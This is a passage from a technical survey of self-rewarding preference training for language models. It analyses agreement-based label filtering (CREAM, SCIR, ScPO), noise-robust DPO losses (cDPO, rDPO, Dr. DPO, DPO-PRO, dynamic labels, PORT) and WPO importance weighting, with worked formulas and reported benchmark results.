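It is unclear whether this happened in CREAM's own training. The main comparison gives CREAM a rate of 0.73 at this point, but an appendix lists an average of 0.39 for its first round. The researchers call 0.39 acceptable because training would not rely heavily on reversed preferences. But any rate below 0.5 reverses the preference. If the appendix is right, CREAM trained weakly against its own labels in the first round, and accuracy still rose. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the method works by identifying reliable labels.

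The way CREAM measures agreement in the first round may explain such a low rate. The previous version is then the original model, which is also the reference model, so its implicit reward is zero for every answer. The published code by Wang and colleagues instead uses the original model's log-probabilities for its ranking. The current model's score is its own log-probability minus the original model's, so the original model's log-probability raises an answer in one ranking and lowers it in the other. A long answer can easily come last in the first ranking and first in the second even when its quality is not in doubt.

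From the second round on, high agreement is ambiguous for different reasons. Wang and colleagues report an average agreement rate of 0.92 for the second round in their appendix and present it as a sign of stability. But each version learns from its predecessor's labels, so some of the agreement only shows that the training worked. Smaller updates also leave the rankings more alike, and an unchanged model would agree with its predecessor perfectly.

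Disagreement between model versions can expose a mistake. When asked for the date six weeks after 5 March, a model from the plain loop answered 5 April instead of 16 April. That version ranked the answer first among its samples, but the next version ranked it third. If both had ranked it first, the mistake would have counted as agreement. Two versions that always prefer "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa", or a long answer to a short one, agree on every such comparison. If the prompts bring out such a bias, the agreement rate stays high while the labels get worse.

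A second ranker should work better if its faults differ from the model's. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the outside reward only to measure agreement, while the model still made the labels. After one round, Llama-2 reached 50.16% with the outside reward as second ranker, compared with 48.83% with its own previous version. Llama-3 did not improve, reaching 81.58% with the outside reward and 81.72% with its previous version.

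### Agreement between two judges in one model

A single version of a model can also judge a pair in two ways, with a grading prompt and with its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two in a Mistral-7B model during plain self-rewarding training. The two judgements disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

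The grading prompt seems to have been the weaker judge. On RewardBench, the prompted Mistral-7B chose the better answer only about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A judge that guesses will agree with any other judge on half of all pairs, so we can infer little from the disagreement about how accurate the implicit reward is.

Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. Let $P$ be the policy's implied probability that the first answer is better, and $Q$ the probability that the judge gives to the first answer when prompted to compare the two. $Q$ is an average over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. When one judge is more than 70% sure of either answer, training adjusts the other judge. If $P$ is the confident one, the loss for $Q$ is

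$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)$$

with $P$ held fixed. $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$, which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. A matching term adjusts $P$ when $Q$ is confident. At every training step, both judges label each pair again, and DPO uses the pair only if the labels match:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{labels match}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

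The entropy term stops the judges from agreeing by both settling at 50%. It also makes them overconfident. The entropy cancels part of the KL divergence, which leaves

$$-Q\log P - (1-Q)\log(1-P)$$

With $P$ fixed at 0.8, this equals $1.61 - 1.39\,Q$, which is lowest when $Q$ is 1, not 0.8. Minimizing it therefore pushes one judge toward certainty even when the other is only 80% confident. CREAM softens the label when it is in doubt, but SCIR drops the pair if the judges disagree and otherwise trains on a hard label.

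The results were nonetheless much better than those of the plain loop. Every method in this table trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with 4,000 prompts each, and the scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Source of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted grading | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
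| Outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

SCIR's answers doubled in average length over the three rounds, an increase the length-controlled score is meant to correct for. With an instruction-tuned Mistral, SCIR's win rate rose from 22.06% to 35.02%, while the plain loop's rose from 23.52% to 24.01%. The plain loop's answers also grew much longer than SCIR's. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed under any of the methods.

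Zhou and colleagues tested how much of this gain came from requiring agreement by repeating the last round with one component removed each time. The win rate was 22.43% without the matching requirement and 22.69% without the consistency loss, compared with 24.92% for the full method. Both components helped, but the model had started the round at 18.49%, so removing either one still left most of the round's improvement. The researchers did not test removing both at once. SCIR also updates its labels at every step, while the other methods label the pairs once per round, which could account for some of its lead.

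On RewardBench, the pairs on which the two judges agreed had more accurate labels than either judge produced alone, both in SCIR and in the plain loop. To see why this can happen, suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 36% of pairs and both wrong on 16%, so when they agree, they are right 69% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows a danger in training judges to agree. If one becomes a copy of the other, they agree on every pair but are right on only 60%, so their agreement adds no information. SCIR did not reach that point in these experiments. With the instruction-tuned model, the accuracy of the agreed labels rose over the rounds, whereas it fell in the plain loop. But this accuracy was measured on RewardBench, which contains answers from other models, not the policy's own.

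Judges with different weights can still make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that a model had learned to produce while training with its own judgement as the reward.

### Agreement between sampled solutions

For a problem with a definite answer, the model can solve it several times and count how often each final answer appears. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, built a training loop called ScPO on these counts. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes "chosen", and one with the least common becomes "rejected". If $V(y)$ is the number of solutions that share the final answer of $y$, and $k$ is the number of solutions, the pair gets the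 weight

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

If six solutions end in 18, one in 20 and one in 24, the weight is (6 − 1)/8 = 0.63. If the votes split four, three and one, it is 0.38. The full loss multiplies two terms by this weight:

$$w\left[-\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second makes the chosen solution more likely in absolute terms, where $|y_w|$ is the length of that solution and $\alpha$ is 1. ScPO also drops a problem if its most common answer gets too few votes. In the first round, the cut-off is half the votes.

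This weighting does single out doubtful pairs, which CREAM's average cannot do, but the labels themselves stay hard.

Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3 8B for two rounds and compared ScPO with other ways of labelling its solutions:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.17% | 14.46% |
| Outside reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions, no rejected answers | 56.71% | 16.96% |
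| ScPO with every weight set to 1 | 62.62% | 18.74% |
| ScPO | 63.91% | 19.72% |
| Correct answers as labels | 64.29% | 20.32% |

ScPO, which uses no correct answers, scored within a point of training on correct answers. But the ScPO run also had extra practice problems, written by the model, that the run with correct answers lacked. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, ScPO raised an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B from 11.6% to 18.1%, ahead of the 70B version's 17.2%. Only ZebraLogic's test puzzles are public, so ScPO trained the model on those, without their solutions, and on variants of them.

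Most of the gain comes from using votes to choose the pairs, and the vote-based weights add only a small part. With every weight set to 1, the model still gained 21 of the 23 points on GSM8K. The weights helped most in the first round, adding 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH. When the trained models answered MATH problems by majority vote, the unweighted version did better, scoring 25.58% to the weighted version's 24.58%.

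Raising the cut-off makes the pairs more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues used the correct answers to MATH problems to measure this trade-off over one round. The second column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the chosen solution was correct than the rejected one.

| Votes required | Accuracy gap in the pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
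| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.44% |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.34% |
| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.36% |
| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.76% |

The strictest cut-off produced the cleanest pairs but the worst model, probably because the 700 pairs it kept were too few to learn from. A filter based on agreement can therefore fail by discarding too many pairs as well as by keeping mislabelled ones.

Vote counts tracked correctness closely. Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when the order by votes always matches the order by correctness, was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. The correlation depends on having enough samples. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.39 with two solutions per problem to 0.89 with 16.

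Votes work well here because wrong answers tend to scatter. Suppose a model gives the right number 40% of the time and each of six wrong numbers 10% of the time. The right number will usually win the vote, even though most solutions are wrong. A preference label has only two possible values, so the wrong verdicts on a pair all agree. If each verdict on a pair of essays is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single verdict.

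Other methods use other kinds of agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* describes a reward for solutions whose intermediate steps consistently support their own final answer over other answers. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model on the consistency of its own verdicts and written critiques, without human-annotated data.

Training on votes also makes the same level of agreement, such as six votes out of eight, weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In ScPO, the share of solutions that gave the most common answer rose with each round on every task. Prasad and colleagues attribute this partly to better accuracy, but also to a loss of variety from preference training and to the model learning to give the majority answer on the first try. For the second round, they raised the vote cut-off to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. They also sampled extra solutions at a higher temperature,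 which makes the output more random, because the model no longer produced enough differing answers to reject. A third round added less than half a point on either benchmark.

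## Soft labels and losses designed for wrong labels

Agreement checks try to identify doubtful labels, while other methods assume that some labels are wrong and change the loss to limit the damage. Researchers developed most of these methods for labels from people or a fixed judge, and usually assumed that the mistakes were random. A model that labels its own answers makes random mistakes too, but it also makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

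### Random and systematic errors

For a given pair, let $\eta$ be the true probability that the first answer is preferred. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the probability that the recorded label favours the first answer as

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1\,(1-\eta)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance that a preference for the first answer is recorded as a preference for the second, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the chance of the opposite mistake. Both can differ from pair to pair. DPO fits the recorded labels, so with enough similar pairs its margin settles at $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead of $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$.

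The simplest assumption is a single flip rate $\varepsilon$ for every pair, in both directions. If $\eta$ is 0.9 and 20% of labels flip, then $q$ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Such flips weaken a preference, but they can't reverse it unless more than half the labels flip.

A biased judge can reverse the learned preference. For example, a judge might always be right when the longer answer is better but wrong 60% of the time when the shorter one is better. If both cases are equally common, its overall error rate is 30%. But most of its labels are wrong when the shorter answer is better, so DPO learns to prefer the worse answer in those cases, and collecting more labels from this judge would only reinforce the mistake.

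### Conservative DPO and rDPO

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, replaces every label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

CREAM's loss has the same form, but CREAM remeasures the amount of smoothing each round. The loss is lowest at a margin of $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a difference of 13.9 in implicit reward.

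Smoothing limits how confident the policy becomes, but *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that it doesn't recover the true preference. In the example above, random flips have already lowered the average label from 0.9 to 0.74, and smoothing lowers it further, to 0.64.

Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it. Writing $\ell(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, the new loss is

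$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a 20% flip rate, the two weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose the loss is $\ell(m)$ with the correct label and $\ell(-m)$ with the flipped one. In the 80% of cases where the label is correct, rDPO's loss is $1.33\,\ell(m) - 0.33\,\ell(-m)$. In the other 20%, it is $1.33\,\ell(-m) - 0.33\,\ell(m)$. On average, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel and exactly $\ell(m)$ remains. The same weights turn the average label of 0.74 back into 0.9.

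The negative weight has a cost, which shows in how hard each loss pushes the margin of a single pair upwards. These are the values for $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| Current margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

The push from cDPO is 0.2 below DPO's, so it reaches zero at the target margin and then turns negative. The push from rDPO is 0.33 above DPO's, so it never falls below 0.33. A single hard-labelled pair therefore has no finite target margin under rDPO, and its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. Only opposite labels on similar pairs can prevent this. With a flip rate of 20%, at least 20% of the labels on those pairs must be opposite to keep the loss from falling without limit, and more than 20% must be opposite to give a finite target.

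A self-judge that always reports its favourite may never supply those opposite labels, and rDPO then pushes the policy towards that favourite harder than DPO would. The length-biased judge causes a different problem. Suppose the researchers know its overall error rate of 30% exactly, and that the policy can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The policy's implied preference for the better answer then ends up here:

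| Method | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | towards 100% | 40% |
| cDPO | 70% | 46% |
| rDPO | towards 100% | 25% |

rDPO's correction turns 0.4 into (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.25. It amplifies whatever most labels favour, which helps if the minority labels are random mistakes and hurts if the majority share a bias. cDPO does the least damage here, but only because it learns less from every pair.

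Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on rDPO's error that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. rDPO needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to match the bound for clean labels when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, and its bound on the policy's reward covers only log-linear policies, which are much simpler than language models.

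In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the preference labels at random. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The low score for cDPO is consistent with double shrinkage. The flips leave 60% of labels correct, and smoothing by another 40% lowers the average label to 0.52, where 0.5 means no preference.

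These conditions suited rDPO unusually well. The researchers had kept only pairs whose true rewards clearly differed, so every label that preferred the worse answer was an error. The errors were also random. They suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation when it is unknown. A self-rewarding loop could do this only with trusted labels from outside the loop, because validation labels from the same judge would contain the same biases.

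### Dr. DPO trusts the pairs that the policy already gets "right"

Distributionally robust optimisation, which doesn't require a known flip rate, trains a model on a set of data distributions close to the observed one, usually by giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use it to prepare a model for unfamiliar prompts. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to a set of preference models, to guard against a change in whose preferences count. Neither method is designed for wrong labels, and giving extra weight to high-loss pairs could make the effect of wrong labels worse, because mislabelled pairs often have a high loss.

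Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed for wrong labels, does the reverse. They describe it as optimising against the worst case, but their objective looks for the nearby distribution on which the policy fits the labels best. This leads to the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

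where the average runs over pairs and $\beta'$ controls how selective the method is. In the gradient, each pair gets a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so the weight is highest when the policy already ranks the pair as labelled.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs whose labels the policy gives probabilities of 90% and 37%. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the first pair gets a weight of 2 and the second practically 0. With the default of $\beta' = 1$, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. The new weight largely undoes DPO's emphasis on pairs that contradict the policy. Under DPO, a pair with a margin of −4 counts about 55 times as heavily in the gradient as one with a margin of +4. Under Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$, they count equally.

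The loss also affects how confident the policy becomes. Take a group of similar pairs in which a share $q$ of the labels favour the same kind of answer. With $\beta' = 1$, the group contributes

$$q\,\sigma(m) + (1-q)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

to the average inside the logarithm, and Dr. DPO tries to make this as large as possible. The expression is a straight line in $\sigma(m)$. If $q$ is even slightly above one half, a larger margin is always better, so a share of 55% becomes near-certainty given enough training. For $\beta'$ above 1 there is a finite target,

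$$m = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is twice DPO's target when $\beta' = 2$ and approaches DPO's as $\beta'$ grows.

Near-certainty is the right result if the true preference is certain and the other 45% of labels are mistakes, but if people are split 55 to 45, the labels are accurate and the loss has created the overconfidence. With the length-biased judge and the default setting, Dr. DPO would push the preference for a better but shorter answer from 40% towards zero.

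In many self-rewarding loops, the current policy is also the reference model for the next round, so every margin starts at 0 and all the weights are equal. Dr. DPO then gives more weight to whichever labels the policy learns to fit first. These labels probably follow a common pattern, such as favouring the longer answer. The labels that lose weight would include those that correctly go against the judge's usual bias.

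Wu and colleagues tested random label flips with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human preference labels. Accuracy in this table is how often the policy's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs the same way as their labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
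|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| cDPO | 63.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO scored best on every measure. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ was not a substitute, since no value made up for reversing 40% of the labels in a separate test with film reviews. But Dr. DPO's win rate was higher with 40% of the labels reversed than with none, although its accuracy fell by seven points. Wrong labels shouldn't improve a model, so the win rates probably depend on something besides how well a method resists them. Accuracy is clearer evidence, but it measures only whether the policy ranks the two responses correctly and would not reveal overconfidence.

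*ROPO* (2024) goes further by removing suspect pairs altogether. It alternates between training with a loss that suppresses the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and filtering out pairs according to their loss. Because the discarded pairs may have contained useful information, it also uses rejection sampling to compensate. In a self-judging loop, this filter would have the same weakness as Dr. DPO's weights, since a low loss shows only that the policy's preference matches the label.

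### DPO-PRO and the uncertain label

Dr. DPO infers which labels are doubtful from the policy. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, instead use a probability that comes with the label, such as the share of a judge's votes. They argue that the prompts and answers are known, so a robust method should guard only against errors in the preference. Their method, DPO-PRO, takes a soft label $q$ and trains on the worst label $p$ within a certain chi-squared distance of it:

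$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho \qquad\text{or}\qquad |p-q| \le \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

The radius $\rho$ sets how much error to allow for. The permitted error is largest when $q$ is one half and falls to zero as $q$ approaches certainty.

For any label $p$, the loss is $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. Since $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, this simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(-m) - p\,m$$

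This is a straight line in $p$, so the highest loss is always at one end of the permitted range. If the policy favours the first answer, the worst label is the lowest one allowed, and if it favours the second, the worst label is the highest:

$$\hat{p} = \begin{cases} \max\big\{0,\; q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\} & m>0 \\[2pt] \min\big\{1,\; q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\} & m\le 0 \end{cases}$$

Except where the label reaches 0 or 1, this is the same as adding $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$ to the soft-label DPO loss. The added term penalizes both positive and negative margins, most strongly when the label is close to one half.

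A weak preference can't overcome this penalty. For $q$ above one half, the best margin is positive only if the lowest permitted label is still above one half. At the cut-off, $(q-\tfrac12)^2 = \rho\,q(1-q)$. Replacing $q(1-q)$ with $\tfrac14-(q-\tfrac12)^2$ and solving gives

$$q = \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.65. The next table shows the effect on different labels:

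| Soft label | Best margin, ordinary soft label | Lowest permitted label | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.555 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | 0.916 | 2.39 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | no limit |

If a judge's soft label correctly marks a comparison as close, DPO-PRO ignores that comparison. But judges often give near-certain labels when they are guessing, as GPT-4o did on JudgeBench. DPO-PRO would lower a vote share of 0.97 only to 0.916, which is still a strong preference, and it would give no protection when the vote is unanimous. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hard labels turn DPO-PRO into ordinary DPO, and suggest smoothing them first. Smoothing gives every pair the same uncertainty, though, so it can't separate the close comparisons from the clear ones.

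To test the method, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They used a reward model's preference probabilities $q^*$ as the truth and corrupted them like this:

$$q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*)$$

The scores are win rates against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by the reward model:

| Method | No noise | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ |
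|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80% | 28.23% | 21.77% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40% | 29.14% | 21.36% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.56% | 27.76% | 22.02% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.20% | 27.04% | 24.06% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperformed the others at every noise level on the reward model's measures, but it came behind both at a noise level of 0.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Dr. DPO led at 0 and 0.3, and DPO-PRO led only at 0.6. The comparison with Dr. DPO is uncertain because the paper prints Dr. DPO's loss with the opposite sign from the original. If the researchers ran it that way, they tested a method that favours high-loss pairs.

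The corruption made the labels too weak rather than too strong. At $\alpha = 0.3$, even a certain preference becomes 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, every label lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and points the wrong way. If training used these values directly as soft labels, as the description implies, no label at $\alpha = 0.6$ passed the cut-off for DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$, so it had nothing to learn. It would then have won by staying close to its starting point while the other methods learned reversed preferences.

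A second experiment used labels more like those of a self-judge. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair ten times, and the share of its votes became the soft label. The task was to write reward functions that decide which mothers in an Indian health programme get a call from a health worker. With the original vote shares, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With labels corrupted at $\alpha = 0.3$, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. DPO-PRO's large improvement with corrupted labels is hard to explain, so these results are weak evidence of robustness.

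### Labels that move during training

Even when labellers are honest, a single comparison of two answers can mislead a model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) constructs a case with three answers, one of which is poor and rarely compared. With a probability of at least about 10%, the poor answer appears once and wins by luck, which leads DPO and IPO to a clearly worse policy, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference model.

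Their remedy is to let the label change during training. Let $d$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one; this method has no reference model. When all the recorded labels for a pair agree, the label $l$ starts at 1 and moves towards the policy's own implied preference:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\,\sigma(d_t)$$

Training also moves the policy towards the label, and it moves faster the more often the pair appears. The outcome depends on which gets there first. In the continuous version of this process, they meet where

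$$d - d_0 = R\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

Here $d_0$ is the starting value of $d$, and $R$ is the policy's speed divided by the label's. If the policy starts undecided, the implied preference ends at 51% when $R$ is 0.1, as for a rare pair, at 84% when $R$ is 10, and at 97% when $R$ is 100. The policy stays near its original preference when there is little evidence and approaches the recorded labels when there is a lot.

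This makes sense for upsets caused by chance, which matter less with repetition. It works poorly against a self-judge's bias, because the bias recurs in thousands of similar pairs and would look like well-supported evidence. The dynamic labels would leave most of it in place.

Rashidinejad and Tian combined dynamic labels with a new objective called POWER, which divides log-probabilities by answer length and adds a term that makes chosen answers more likely. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B, either on existing answers or on the model's own answers with labels from an outside reward model. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

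| Method | HelpSteer2, existing answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, existing answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.52% | 40.87% | 22.53% | 44.20% |
| cDPO | 19.06% | 42.27% | 21.06% | 44.96% |
| ROPO | 21.24% | 41.03% | 22.91% | 45.55% |
| POWER | 29.57% | 43.52% | 23.72% | 46.93% |
| POWER with dynamic labels | 31.52% | 47.16% | 27.00% | 48.97% |

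Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points in all four settings. The largest gain over DPO was on existing HelpSteer2 answers, and it came mostly from POWER itself rather than from the dynamic labels. The researchers added no wrong labels in these tests, so the results show that the method helps on ordinary data but don't measure how well it resists a known amount of error.

### Weighting individual tokens

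DPO lowers the probability of a whole rejected answer, including its good parts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, a paper from November 2026, try to limit the effect of wrong labels by weighting each token position separately. PORT ranks the probabilities that the policy gives to all the tokens in a batch and converts them to percentiles between 0 and 1. Let $F_w$ and $F_l$ be the percentiles of the chosen and rejected answers' tokens at the same position. With the settings in the paper, that position's contribution to the margin gets the weight

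$$w = 1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_l - F_w)}$$

The weight is 1.74 if the chosen token is at the 80th percentile and the rejected one at the 30th, and 1.29 if the percentiles are swapped. Like Dr. DPO, PORT gives a label more weight where it matches the policy's existing preference. Comparing tokens by position is crude, because once two answers diverge, the 20th token of one may not correspond to the 20th token of the other.

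The weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02, so even the least trusted position counts for more than in plain DPO. A weight of 1.5 on every token would be the same as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.5. Some of PORT's advantage could therefore come from a larger effective $\beta$, and testing DPO with that larger $\beta$ would help to separate its effect from that of weighting tokens differently.

With 30% of the preference labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, flipped at random, Llama-2-7B's win rate according to a GPT judge was 56.8% with DPO, 60.5% with cDPO, 61.6% with Dr. DPO, 62.1% with rDPO and 67.6% with PORT. On the newer Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6% and Dr. DPO 52.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between PORT's runs. cDPO beat DPO on Llama-2-7B but had lower win rates than DPO in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, so the value of simple label smoothing seems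 to depend on the set-up.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the kind of error, which matters more for self-judging. They compared uniform flips with flips that were more likely when two answers had similar rewards. These are win rates on Anthropic's dialogue data at a noise level of 40%:

| Method | Uniform flips | Flips mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
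| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

Both robust methods still helped, but their advantage over DPO shrank by more than three points when the errors fell mostly on close pairs. Self-judges also make many of their errors on close pairs. But these flips were still random in direction, whereas a judge with a length bias would make most of its mistakes in favour of the longer answer.

In the theory behind PORT, Zhu and colleagues prove that, for uniform flips, small adjustments to the weights reduce gradient error if the flip rate is higher than the policy's average implied probability that a correct label is wrong. That probability is 50% at the start of training, so the guarantee doesn't apply until the policy has learned to separate most pairs.

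Dr. DPO, ROPO and PORT all rely on the policy's own ranking to identify reliable labels. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this in a test on 128 pairs. They split the pairs by how clearly a small Qwen2.5 model, before preference training, separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. A reward model agreed with the dataset's labels on 82.8% of the clearly separated pairs and 59.4% of the others. But the labels in this test came from the dataset. When one model supplies both the ranking and the label, agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

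## Reweighting preference data drawn from the wrong distribution

A model can learn little from a correctly labeled preference pair if it would never write either answer. This is common with datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from other models, and it can happen in a self-rewarding loop that reuses pairs from earlier rounds. Generating fresh answers fixes the mismatch but requires new labels. Reweighting avoids the need for new labels by keeping the old pairs and giving more weight to those that resemble what the model writes now.

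### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution using data drawn from another. It weights each example by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose 80% of the answers in a dataset are short and 20% are long, while the current policy writes short and long answers equally often. A short answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a long one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the average loss is 0.4 on short answers and 1.0 on long ones, the unweighted average over the dataset is 0.52. The weighted average is 0.70, which equals the average loss over the policy's own mix of answers.

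The method can't help if the dataset contains no long answers, since there is nothing to weight. It also becomes unreliable when long answers are very rare. If one answer in 100 is long, its weight is 50, and that example counts as much as the other 99 together.

The weights can become far more extreme for whole answers from a language model, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the source model did, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

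### WPO: weighting by the current policy's probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to DPO in *WPO*. They imagine sampling pairs of answers from the current policy, keeping only pairs that already appear in the preference dataset, and copying their labels from there. With unlimited sampling, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Running DPO on the resulting data is equivalent to running it on the original dataset with each pair weighted by that product.

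Using the product directly would let a handful of pairs dominate, so WPO (weighted preference optimization) uses the average log-probability per token:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $m$ is the DPO margin. The weights act as constants in the gradient, so the policy can't lower its loss by making the answers less likely.

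If the tokens of both answers in a pair have an average log-probability of −0.2, each answer's weight is $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ and the pair's weight is 0.67. If the average is −1.5 for both answers, each gets 0.22 and the pair gets 0.05. The pair of probable answers counts about 13 times as much as the pair of improbable ones. Without averaging, it would count about $10^{226}$ times as much if each answer had 200 tokens. Averaging makes the method usable, but the weights no longer match the thought experiment that motivated them.

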